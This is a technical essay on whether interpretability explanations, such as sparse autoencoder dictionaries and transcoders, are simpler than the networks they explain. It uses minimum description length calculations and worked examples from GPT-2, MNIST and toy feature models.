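# Is the Explanation Simpler than the Network? Description Length and Complexity Accounting in Neural Network Interpretability

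## What is being decomposed and what "simpler" could mean

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. They take the network apart and describe what the parts do. In a common recent approach, they train a second network to rewrite the first one's internal signals as combinations of entries from a large learned dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. People or language models then describe each entry.

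These dictionaries can have millions of entries. Each entry has its own vectors, so the explanation may well have more parameters than the network it explains, and it still fails to reproduce part of the signal. In most sciences, a theory with more adjustable constants than observations, plus a table of corrections, would hardly count as an explanation. Whether the same is true of neural networks depends on what we count toward an explanation's complexity and on which of at least four meanings of "simple" we use.

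### Neurons, latents and leftover error

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that each layer of the network updates in turn. These vectors are the model's *activations*, and they change with every input. The *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers in the matrices that update the vectors, and they stay fixed once training ends. In the transformer, the standard design, attention layers carry information from one token position to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the *neurons*.

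Neurons would make the cheapest units of explanation, since the network already contains them. Unfortunately many of them respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual diagnosis is *superposition*: the network represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature gets a direction spread across many neurons. (A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in Arabic script.)

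A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a list of numbers, usually much longer than the vector and mostly zeros, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the vector. Each place on the list is a *latent*, and the number of places is the *dictionary width*. In symbols,

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

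where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly latent $i$ is active, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction belonging to that latent, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. For the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the flow looks like this:

> activation (512 numbers) → encoder → 4,096 latents, nearly all zero → decoder → reconstruction (512 numbers)
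>
> activation − reconstruction = error term

The training objective penalises both the squared reconstruction error and activity among the latents. A common alternative, described in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), keeps only the K most active latents and sets the rest to zero. The average number of latents active on one token is called *L0*. The latents are labelled after training. There are too many for people to label by hand, so a language model usually does the labelling. It compares texts on which a latent is strongly active with texts on which it is weakly active, and proposes a concept that separates them.

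Widening the dictionary changes what the latents stand for. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of many widths on the same 512 neurons, the widest with 131,072 latents. In the narrowest, a single latent covered base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three covered it. One responded mostly to letters, one responded mostly to digits, and the third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, many more covered base64. This is called *feature splitting*, and the third latent is a decent argument for it, since nobody had looked for that distinction. But one of the wider dictionaries also has over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, and it is much less clear how those help a reader.

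An SAE describes the activations at one place in a network, but not how the network computed them. A *transcoder* is trained to approximate that computation. The version by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda is a wider, sparsely active substitute for an MLP layer, trained to predict the layer's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer variant, whose latents read at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP layers with transcoders gives a *replacement model*. The best one for the paper's 18-layer test network chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases, on a set of prompts that excluded those where the original was wrong or most confident.

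Half is not enough for studying a particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues then add the error terms back. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* makes the same distinction between a full replacement model and a local one with the reconstruction error restored. The corrected model matches the original exactly, but only because the error terms make up the difference, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that the match does not guarantee the same mechanism. The error terms also add complexity, since each one has as many entries as the vector it corrects, differs on every token, and has no label.

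*Parameter decomposition* splits the weights instead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) writes each weight matrix of a 67-million-parameter language model as a sum of *subcomponents*, which are matrices specified by two vectors each, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. Only a small fraction of the subcomponents should matter on any one input.

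These methods describe different objects. An SAE describes a collection of activation vectors, a transcoder describes the input-output behaviour of a layer, and a parameter decomposition describes the weights. One of these objects may have a short description while another does not. There is a similar confusion in learning theory. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) points out that one tradition measures the compression of weights and another the compression of representations, and that the two developed separately under the same name.

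### The minimum description length principle

The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle is the obvious tool for comparing different kinds of explanations on one scale. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, and Peter Grünwald's 2007 book *The Minimum Description Length Principle* is the standard treatment. Its core idea, as Grünwald and Roos put it in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), is that the shortest description of some data provides the best explanation of them.

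The oldest way to measure such a description is a *two-part code*. A sender first transmits a hypothesis $H$ and then the data $D$ with the help of that hypothesis, and pays for both:

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

A hypothesis that fits the data well keeps the second part of the message short, because that part only has to encode how the data deviate from the hypothesis. But a hypothesis that fits every random detail of the data needs such a long description that the saving disappears.

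Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001 from beginning to end. Sending it literally costs 10,000 bits. The sender could instead transmit a short program:

`for i = 1 to 2500; print '0001'; next; halt`

That is 43 characters, or 344 bits at 8 bits per character. The rule has no exceptions, so the second part takes no bits. If noise flips ten of the bits, the program still gets the other 9,990 right, and the sender can append a list of corrections. Each position among 10,000 takes 14 bits to write down, and the number of corrections takes another 14, so the list of ten adds 154 bits.

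| Message | Rule | Data given the rule | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal string, no rule | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rule, no flipped bits | 344 | 0 | 344 |
| Rule, 10 flipped bits | 344 | 154 | 498 |
| Rule, 1,000 flipped bits | 344 | 14,014 | 14,358 |

In the last row, the rule is still right nine times out of ten, but the message is longer than the string, partly because the code lists exceptions inefficiently. A better code needs only about 4,700 bits to list the 1,000 exceptions, which makes the message shorter than the string again.

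A rule also shortens a description only if it saves more bits than it takes to state. If the string held only 82 repetitions, the program (now 41 characters) would take 328 bits, the same as the string it prints, and for any shorter string the program would be longer than the string. Similarly, a learned dictionary takes a large, fixed number of bits to describe, so it shortens the total description only if it is used for enough inputs.

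The example also doesn't count the length of describing the programming language, which sender and receiver already share. Grünwald explains that this omission matters less for long data, because the shortest programs in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant. That guarantee doesn't extend to a particular hypothesis under a particular practical code. The same $H$ can be long under one code and short under another, which is why later versions of MDL replaced the crude two-part code with codes built from a whole family of hypotheses.

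A statistician does not know what generated the data, but an interpretability researcher has the network, which is a complete and error-free description of its own behaviour. This makes the accounting easier than in ordinary statistics. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) uses this to separate the two parts of the code. It fixes how much *distortion*, or reconstruction error, an explanation may leave, and then looks for the least complex explanation within that limit. The network's own length also gives a benchmark for the length of an explanation. At 16 bits per parameter, the 67-million-parameter model that Braun and colleagues decomposed is about 1.07 billion bits long. A longer explanation might still be worth having, but for reasons other than its total length.

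### Four meanings of "simpler"

The most literal meaning of "simpler" is **fewer bits to store the whole explanation**, including the dictionary and whatever corrections it needs to reach the required accuracy. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE as a two-part code in roughly this sense, with the active latents as one part and the decoder as the other. They note that the sender transmits the decoder once but the latents for every input, so with enough data the latents make up most of the description length.

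That observation leads to a second meaning, **fewer bits per input**, and recent papers differ on how much of the dictionary to count. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats the SAE's parameters as shared across inputs and leaves them out of the count. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) spreads the dictionary's bits over the tokens it is used to encode. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) has separate terms for the residual, the coefficients, and whether a dictionary entry is used at all.

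Leaving out the dictionary's description length is reasonable when the goal is to transmit activations, because the dictionary is sent only once. This is less persuasive when the explanation is being compared with the network itself. The network's weights also need to be sent only once, so the same reasoning would leave out their length too, and a receiver who has the weights can regenerate every activation from the text alone.

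Much SAE research instead aims for **fewer active parts per input**, measured by L0 or an equivalent. This measure is appealing largely because training can penalise it directly. But it leaves out the information needed to specify which parts are active, and the complexity of each part. A dictionary that is just a lookup table, with one latent for every activation vector in the dataset, would have an L0 of 1. Braun and colleagues note that a decomposition of weights can similarly use few parts by treating the whole network as a single component. They therefore separately require a decomposition to be *minimal*, with few components needed on any input, and *simple*, with little machinery in each component.

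L0 can also mislead in a subtler way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a toy Boolean-logic model whose true circuit is known. On this model, common sparsity penalties can favour a transcoder that replaces a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The transcoder's outputs still match the model's, but it misrepresents how the model computes them.

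The last meaning is **less effort for a human reader**, which is presumably the one most people care about and is also the hardest to define. Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computational capacity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that code length alone could be a substitute for measuring this effort. A pseudorandom number generator is a short description of its output, but that description is of no use to an observer with realistic computing power and no access to the seed, who cannot tell the output from noise.

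Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement that no bit count includes, *independent additivity*. A reader should be able to understand each latent separately and get the explanation of the whole by adding up the explanations of the parts. Otherwise the reader has to consider pairs of latents, whose number grows with the square of the dictionary width, and then larger groups. An explanation with separable parts can still be hard to follow because of its size. Ameisen and colleagues have only about a hundred latents active per token, but the graph of influences among them can reach millions of edges on a short prompt. Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which is more than anyone can take in at once.

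### A case where the meanings disagree

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a toy example of feature splitting to show how these can differ. Let feature A be "the text is in French" and feature B be "the text is about cooking", and let each hold for 10% of inputs. One SAE has one latent for each feature and reconstructs the activations for French text about cooking by adding the two latents' contributions. Another has three mutually exclusive latents: French but not cooking, cooking but not French, and both. The two SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well. The bit counts below are for a sender that encodes each latent separately, as an on-off signal.

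| | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| Directions to store | 2 | 3 |
| A and B independent (both on 1% of inputs): L0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| A and B independent: bits per input | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| A and B strongly correlated (both on 9%): L0 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| A and B strongly correlated: bits per input | 0.938 | 0.598 |

The split dictionary is always simpler by L0. When the features are independent, however, it uses slightly more bits per input, takes more storage, and gives the reader three labels to learn instead of two. A code that exploited the fact that the three latents exclude one another would remove the tiny difference in bits. When the features are strongly correlated, splitting saves 0.34 bits on every input, but the extra direction still has to be stored. If that direction has 512 numbers at 8 bits each, it takes about 12,000 inputs for the savings to match the extra storage.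 The reader might also prefer the split dictionary if "French cooking" is a concept she already has.

Bricken and colleagues found something similar in a real model. They first looked for an information-based measure of quality, on the idea that the best dictionary would minimise the total information of the autoencoder and the data together. This total did not generally track either L0 or how interpretable the latents seemed to them. Runs with hundreds of active latents and low error could have a shorter total description than sparser runs with higher error. They instead inspected latents by hand, alongside reconstruction loss, statistics on how often latents fire, and toy models with known answers. This was one small model and one way of computing the total, so it does not rule out a better code, but it is a reason not to treat any one of the four quantities as a proxy for the rest.

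The available evidence is therefore of several kinds. Parameter counts measure storage, and so, indirectly, do measurements of how fast error falls as dictionaries widen, since these determine the width needed for a given accuracy. Coding calculations and rate-distortion curves measure bits per input. Comparisons with random dictionaries and raw neurons mostly concern the number of active parts and how well a person or a language model can label them. Neither directly measures a reader's effort, which attempts to define understanding through proof length aim to capture more directly. Weight decompositions concern both storage and the number of active parts, because the subcomponents and their remainder must add up to the entire network.

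## Counting the bits in a sparse code

Researchers judged autoencoders by message length long before anyone used them to explain language models. Hinton and Zemel (1993), in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, derived a training objective that minimises the information needed to describe an input's code and its reconstruction error. In another paper that year, Zemel and Hinton also counted the bits needed to describe the model that turns codes back into inputs. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, applied the same accounting to learned sparse dictionaries and used the total length to choose the number of dictionary entries. They also required the message to be shorter than a raw description of the data.

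Ayonrinde and colleagues presented the first full description-length treatment of SAEs at a 2024 workshop on compression. In their two-part code, the sender and receiver first agree on a tolerance, either for the reconstruction error or for how much worse the network predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. For every token, the sender then transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver runs the decoder on these values. The encoder is not part of the message, although it usually has about as many parameters as the decoder.

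Naming one latent out of a dictionary of width $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and its value takes another $B$ bits. With $L_0$ latents active, the cost per token is therefore at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

Doubling the dictionary's width adds only one bit per active latent. A wider dictionary therefore shortens the message if it reduces the number of active latents enough to offset the added bits.

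### The GPT-2 example

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the formula with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose smallest version has activation vectors of 768 numbers. A publicly available SAE for its layer 8 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. They allow 7 bits per value, because latents are never negative and an 8-bit number can therefore drop its sign bit. They compare this SAE with two extremes, the raw activations and a lookup table with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257.

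| Code | Numbers sent per token | Bits to name them | Bits for their values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 950 | 455 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | 0 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One latent per possible sequence | 1 | 1,999 | 7 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the lookup table, which doesn't follow from its own formula. Naming the latent takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. The formula adds 7 bits for the value, but the printed figure comes from multiplying by 7. When a reader asked about this on the forum where the work also appeared, Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE needs. The SAE is therefore still the shortest of the three, but its margin over the lookup table is much smaller.

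A bigger problem with the lookup table is that nearly all of its entries are for sequences nobody will ever write. A table covering only the tokens in a real dataset of a billion tokens would need 30 bits to name an entry and 7 for the value, or 37 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE needs. But each entry in its decoder stores 768 numbers and is used for only one token. At 7 bits per number, the decoder alone adds 5,376 bits per token, exactly as much as sending the raw activations. The per-token formula therefore can't exclude memorisation unless it also counts the bits needed to send the decoder.

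The comparison with raw activations is also uneven, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the SAE explains 93% of the variance and the other two codes have no reconstruction error. By standard rate-distortion theory, an ideal code that may lose 7% of the variance needs at most 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,470 bits, and fewer if the 768 numbers are correlated. Most of the gap between 1,405 and 5,376 bits therefore comes from the permitted error rather than sparsity.

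On the other hand, the formula overstates the SAE's description length because it includes bits for the order of the 65 latents, which carries no information. *Structuring Sparsity* uses the exact number of bits needed to choose $k$ latents out of $D$, which is $\log_2\binom{D}{k}$. For 65 out of 25,000, that is about 647 bits instead of 950, which reduces the SAE's total to roughly 1,100. At equal error, the SAE's code may still be somewhat shorter than a good dense code, but nowhere near four times shorter. These lengths exclude the bits needed to describe each code's decoder.

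### Why each latent gets its own code

If short messages were all that mattered, a nonlinear decoder could probably shorten them further. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude most such decoders because they break independent additivity, the requirement that a reader can understand each latent separately. In symbols, if $e(\mathbf{z})$ is the explanation of a whole set of latent activations and $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the part belonging to latent $i$, they require

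$$e(\mathbf{z}) \approx \sum_i e(\mathbf{z}_i).$$

Vectors are summed by ordinary addition, and English descriptions by something like stringing adjectives together. An SAE's linear decoder automatically satisfies the condition for vectors, since each latent adds its own direction regardless of which others are active. This doesn't guarantee that the English labels add up the same way. The labels for "not" and "good" might each be accurate and still leave a reader to work out what they mean together.

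The requirement also restricts how the sender may count bits. The description length has to be the sum of the lengths for the separate latents. For a latent that is simply on with probability $p$ and off otherwise, an ideal code needs on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input, which is the latent's *entropy*. If all 25,000 GPT-2 latents were on equally often, their on-off entropies would add up to about 652 bits, so coding them separately costs almost nothing extra compared with the exact count above. Unequal frequencies would reduce the sum.

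Separate codes waste bits, though, whenever latents depend on one another, because the sum of the latents' separate entropies exceeds their joint entropy by exactly the amount of statistical dependence among them. Minimising the sum therefore favours dictionaries whose latents switch on and off independently. This explains most of what follows, because the toy examples compare different ways of dividing up the same events.

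### When splitting a latent saves bits

The example of French and cooking has a general form. Let two on-off features A and B have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and let both be present with probability $q$. The dictionary with one latent per feature and the split one, with latents for "A only", "B only" and "both", then cost:

| | Two latents | Three exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | $p_A + p_B$ | $p_A + p_B - q$ |
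| Bits per input | $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$ | $H(p_A - q) + H(p_B - q) + H(q)$ |

The split dictionary's L0 is lower by $q$, so minimising L0 favours splitting any two features that ever occur together, even if they are unrelated.

The number of bits behaves differently. For rare features, reducing the frequency of the A latent by $q$ saves about $q\log_2(1/p_A)$ bits, and reducing that of the B latent saves about $q\log_2(1/p_B)$. The new latent costs about $q\log_2(e/q)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. The savings exceed the cost when

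$$q > e\,p_A\,p_B .$$

Independent features occur together with probability $p_A p_B$. Splitting therefore shortens the message only if A and B occur together more than about 2.7 times as often as they would if they were independent.

Ayonrinde and colleagues present this as a way for description length to limit undesirable splitting, and in their diagram splitting saves bits only when the correlation is large enough, but the correlation required can be very small. When each feature is present on 10% of inputs, the break-even correlation is about 0.16. At 1% it is about 0.017. The forum version gives $p_A$ as a rule of thumb for the correlation below which splitting doesn't save bits, which is correct and slightly cautious. An average latent in the GPT-2 dictionary is active on only 0.26% of tokens. For two latents that rare, the break-even correlation is below 0.005, and plenty of loosely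 related concepts would presumably exceed that.

Ayonrinde and colleagues consider an SAE of fixed width with one latent still undecided. It could represent "both A and B", which may shorten the code, or a direction the dictionary doesn't yet cover, which would probably reduce the error. The combination has to beat that alternative. This condition is stricter than the inequality above, so it limits splitting a bit more. The toy example can't show how much splitting occurs in large language models, which has to be measured empirically.

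### Animals and birds

A hierarchy gives the sender another option. Every bird is an animal, so a latent for "bird" can be active only on inputs where "animal" is true. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a conventional SAE would tend to learn "bird" and "animal that isn't a bird", since these are never active together. A sender who knows the hierarchy can first transmit whether there is an animal, and mention birds only if there is. The cost is then

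$$H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_B/p_A),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are now the probabilities of an animal and of a bird.

The table adds a comparison that the paper doesn't make, in which the sender keeps the general "animal" latent but codes "bird" separately. Animals appear in 10% of inputs and birds in 5%.

| Code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "other animal" | 0.10 | 0.573 |
| "Animal" and "bird", coded separately | 0.15 | 0.755 |
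| "Animal", then "bird" only if there is an animal | 0.15 | 0.569 |

(The paper prints the L0 of the hierarchical code as $p_A + p_{B|A}$, which would be 0.6 here. The expected number of active latents is $p_A + p_B$, or 0.15. L0 ranks the codes in the same order either way.)

L0 is lower for the exclusive latents. In this two-latent case, the hierarchical code is always shorter than the code for the exclusive latents, as Ayonrinde and colleagues claim, but in this example it saves less than 1%. I think the second row shows the more useful effect. A general "animal" latent adds about 0.18 bits if the sender ignores the hierarchy, and none if the sender uses it. So description length under the hierarchical code at least doesn't penalise a dictionary for having the general concept.

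This doesn't extend automatically to bigger families. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of animal, with at most one per image. Ten exclusive latents take 0.808 bits per input. A parent latent with ten children takes 0.938 bits if the sender reports on each child separately, because this code ignores the fact that the children are mutually exclusive. To use fewer bits than the ten exclusive latents, the sender has to name the kind with a single symbol, which takes 3.3 bits whenever there is an animal and brings the average to 0.801. The ten children then share one code, and the reader has to treat the family as a single feature with ten values.

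Later designs build the hierarchy into the network. The SAE in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) runs a small low-level SAE only when the corresponding high-level latent is active, which also saves computation. Finding the right hierarchy is harder than using one, because a latent that is active only when another is active often has an unrelated meaning. Cao (2026) found this in *Tree SAE* and added a condition on how parent and child contribute to the reconstruction. A sender could save bits with the unrelated pairs too, since the saving depends only on when latents are active.

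### Strokes in handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the whole procedure on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with a range of widths and sparsities and compared those that reached the same mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. They rounded the latents' values to about 5 bits each, which changed the error by only about 0.0001. Finally, they computed the entropy of each latent's rounded values and added up the entropies.

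The narrowest dictionaries had many latents active per image. Their description length grew in proportion to L0 because most of the bits encoded the latents' values. These latents looked like dots or small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. The widest dictionaries used few latents per image but needed many bits to specify which ones, and their latents resembled whole digits from the training set. Dictionaries between these extremes gave the shortest descriptions, and their latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

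The result is appealing because most people would describe a handwritten digit by its strokes. It also differs from what Bricken and colleagues found in their small language model, where total information didn't reliably identify the dictionaries they considered interpretable. But the MNIST experiment can't settle that disagreement. These SAEs reconstructed images, so there was no network whose computation they could explain, and the experiment doesn't show that the same minimum exists in a language model or that its latents would be good. Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the latents by looking at a sample, and they had to stop training the widest SAEs early to prevent overfitting, which made those latents noisier.

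The count also leaves out the decoder, on the assumption that the dataset is large. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. At 5 bits per number, a dictionary of 1,000 latents would add about 65 bits to each image's description. Including these bits would move the minimum towards narrower dictionaries.

The procedure is also limited to choosing among SAEs already trained for sparsity and low error. It needs a full sweep of models for every tolerance, which takes a lot of compute at the scale of a language model, and Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training objective instead. The best dictionary for a layer may also depend on how much error is tolerated. A commenter on the forum asked whether one SAE might be better at a low bit rate and another at a high one. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that they would expect this, at least with a fixed bit rate, but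 had not tested it rigorously.

### Why the cheapest code may mix concepts

Suppose all of these practical problems were solved. The shortest code might still have latents that a reader would call mixed. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, from May 2026, studies this possibility with a model of the data in which the true concepts are known. Every activation vector is a sum of concept directions, each either present or absent:

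$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_\ell c_\ell \mathbf{v}_\ell, \qquad c_\ell \in \{0,1\}.$$

The paper measures polysemanticity by taking one minus the squared cosine between each latent's direction and the closest concept direction, then averaging over latents. The measure is 0 when every latent matches one concept, and a latent whose direction is an equal mix of two perpendicular concept directions contributes 0.5 to the average. Distortion is the mean squared error, and *rate* means L0 rather than a number of bits.

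The main theorem states that tightening a limit on SAEs' polysemanticity can never reduce the lowest rate they can achieve within a given limit on distortion, or the lowest distortion they can achieve at a given rate. The proof takes only a few lines, because a stricter limit leaves a subset of the original SAEs to choose from, and the best member of a subset can't be better than the best member of the whole set. This makes the theorem very general but rather weak. It would hold for any property in place of polysemanticity, even a meaningless one, and it allows for the possibility that monosemantic latents require no increase in rate or distortion.

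To show that the price can be positive, the paper makes stronger assumptions: the concept directions are perpendicular, and latents write exact zero-or-one combinations of them. A monosemantic SAE then has to obey

$$\text{distortion} + \text{rate} = \text{average number of concepts present}.$$

Each concept that is present either uses one active latent or adds one unit of squared error. A latent that writes two concepts at once is an exception, since it removes two units of error but counts as only one active latent.

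In the splitting example, A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. The mixed dictionary below has one latent for "A and B together", one for "A only", and none for "B only".

| Dictionary | Rate (L0) | Distortion | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for A, one for B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.938 |
| One latent for A, none for B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.469 |
| Mixed, A and B together on 9% of inputs | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.517 |
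| Mixed, A and B together on 1% of inputs | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.517 |

With strongly correlated concepts, the mixed dictionary has a tenth of the error of the A-only dictionary at the same rate. By the identity above, a monosemantic SAE would need a rate of at least 0.19 to match it. The mixed dictionary takes only about 10% more bits, so the reduction in error is worthwhile by either measure. When the concepts are independent, the mixed dictionary is still better by L0, but it takes 10% more bits to remove 10% of the error, which is not clearly worthwhile.

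That last row bears on the paper's surprising claim that optimal SAEs mix concepts because the concepts occur together, not because they are correlated. In its worked example, an SAE has two latents for three concepts. It can give latents to concepts $j$ and $k$ and drop $i$, or it can replace the $j$ latent with one that writes $i$ and $j$ whenever both are present. If both latents can be active at once, the second option has lower error exactly when $j$ appears with $i$ more often than without it. Three independent concepts that are each present 60% of the time meet this condition without being correlated. Concepts in a sparse code are much rarer, though, and if $i$ is rare but present more than half the time that $j$ is, the two are strongly correlated. The distinction between co-occurrence and correlation is correct, but it probably matters less for real dictionaries than in the toy model.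 It also depends partly on using L0 as the rate, because the number of bits in the splitting example did depend on correlation.

The paper's experiments on synthetic data relax one of these assumptions by placing 20 concepts in only six dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. The same tradeoffs appear. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* concludes that reducing polysemanticity without a worse rate or distortion requires different training data, not a better architecture or optimiser. I would limit this conclusion to SAEs judged by L0, because a hierarchical code changes the number of bits needed to keep a general concept, and the theorem doesn't show that bits and L0 must rank dictionaries the same way.

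Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so the paper can't measure polysemanticity there. It checks whether nine existing measures from the SAEBench benchmark behave as the theory suggests. It compares pairs of SAEs for Google's Gemma model in which one SAE is at least as good as the other on both L0 and error, and better on at least one. The theory suggests that this SAE should be the more polysemantic. For SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents, a score based on how well a language model can label the latents ranks the two SAEs in the opposite order in 89% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The best of the nine measures, which tests how well a few latents can predict a known concept, does so in 35%.

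This is weaker evidence against the labelling score than it looks. The theorem compares the best possible SAEs under different limits. A looser limit makes a purer dictionary possible, but ordinary training may not find it, so even a perfect measure of polysemanticity could fail the test on the SAEs people actually train.

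## Charging for reconstruction error and for the dictionary

A replacement model whose dictionary has no latents reconstructs every activation as zero. The error term is then the entire activation, so adding it back gives the same output as the original network on every input. This model explains nothing about the network, even though it matches the network perfectly, has an L0 of 0 and has no dictionary to store.

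Experiments with real dictionaries can have a milder form of the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts SAEs into a language model and holds each error term at the value it had on the original prompt. The model's outputs don't change at all, although the SAEs leave between 6% (at layer 0) and 53% (at layer 22) of the variance unexplained.

A description length removes this loophole if it also counts the bits needed to send the error. With an empty dictionary, the sender transmits every activation in full as error, and the message is as long as it would be with no explanation. A dictionary shortens the message only if it removes more bits from the error than its latents and stored directions add.

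### A code with four charges

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Thomas Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire write out such a code in full. To send an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with a permitted distortion $\delta$, the sender pays

$$L_\delta(\mathbf{x}) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(\mathbf{z}) + L_\delta(\mathbf{r}) + \frac{1}{N}L(\mathbf{D}).$$

The first term names the $k$ active units out of $G$. The second sends their values $\mathbf{z}$, and the third sends the residual $\mathbf{r}$, which is the part of the activation that the units miss. The last term is the length of the dictionary $\mathbf{D}$, spread over the $N$ tokens that share it. (In an image model, a token is a patch of the image.)

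The charge for the residual comes from rate-distortion theory. The sender finds the perpendicular directions along which the residual varies, with variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, and pays

$$L_\delta(\mathbf{r}) = \sum_a \max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\lambda_a}{\delta}\right).$$

Encoding a direction takes one bit per token if its variance is four times the permitted distortion, and no bits if its variance is below the permitted distortion. The same formula gives the number of bits for the values of the active units, weighted by how often each unit is active.

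Fel and colleagues add $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits to the description length for every free parameter in the dictionary, where $N$ is the number of tokens. This is standard in MDL, since a larger dataset can justify specifying each parameter more precisely. The number of bits per token still falls quickly as $N$ grows, so the choice of $N$ determines whether the dictionary's contribution is large or negligible. A dictionary of 32,768 single directions in a 768-dimensional space has about 25 million free parameters, which add 250 bits per token if a million tokens share the dictionary and 0.4 bits if a billion do.

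Some other methods try to shorten the description of the dictionary itself. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allows each dictionary direction to be nonzero only at a few positions fixed before training, so fewer numbers have to be sent. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* instead penalises each entry's largest coefficient across the dataset, which tends to remove entries that are only occasionally or weakly useful.

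The code also needs a value for $\delta$. To avoid an arbitrary choice, Fel and colleagues measured how much error certain tasks can tolerate. They took activations from DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, rounded them more and more coarsely, and passed them to linear classifiers without retraining the classifiers. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly changed until the rounding had destroyed about 20% of the variance, but depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to retain 95% of its accuracy. They therefore compare codes at distortions of 20% and 10%, among others.

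This ties the penalty for error to something people want from the activations, which is better than picking an arbitrary number. But rounding spreads its error fairly evenly, while a sparse dictionary can reconstruct most concepts well and miss one completely, so a task that tolerates a 20% error from rounding might not tolerate the same error from a dictionary.

To avoid abrupt jumps at the threshold, Fel and colleagues calculate each term as $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\lambda_a/\delta)$, which also affects the totals. This formula agrees with the original when the variance is far above the permitted distortion, but at the threshold it adds half a bit where the original adds nothing. If a dictionary met the target exactly and its error were spread evenly over 768 directions, the error would still add 384 bits to its total. Removing error that the task can tolerate would also keep lowering the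 total. This probably gives some advantage to larger units, which leave smaller residuals.

### Blocks in place of single directions

Fel and colleagues use the code to test *block-sparse featurizers*. A block is a group of directions that are active or inactive together, whereas an SAE latent has only one direction. The block's values specify a point in the small space its directions span, so a block suits a concept that varies continuously. For example, InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has a family of neurons that each detect curves in a particular range of orientations. SAE latents divide up the orientations in a similar way, while one block covers the full circle and represents the angle with its values.

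Grouping directions into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to specify which ones are active. Suppose a dictionary has 8,192 blocks of three directions, with 16 blocks active. Specifying the active blocks takes about 164 bits. For an SAE with the same total of 24,576 directions, 48 of them active, it takes about 497 bits, because each active direction has to be specified separately.

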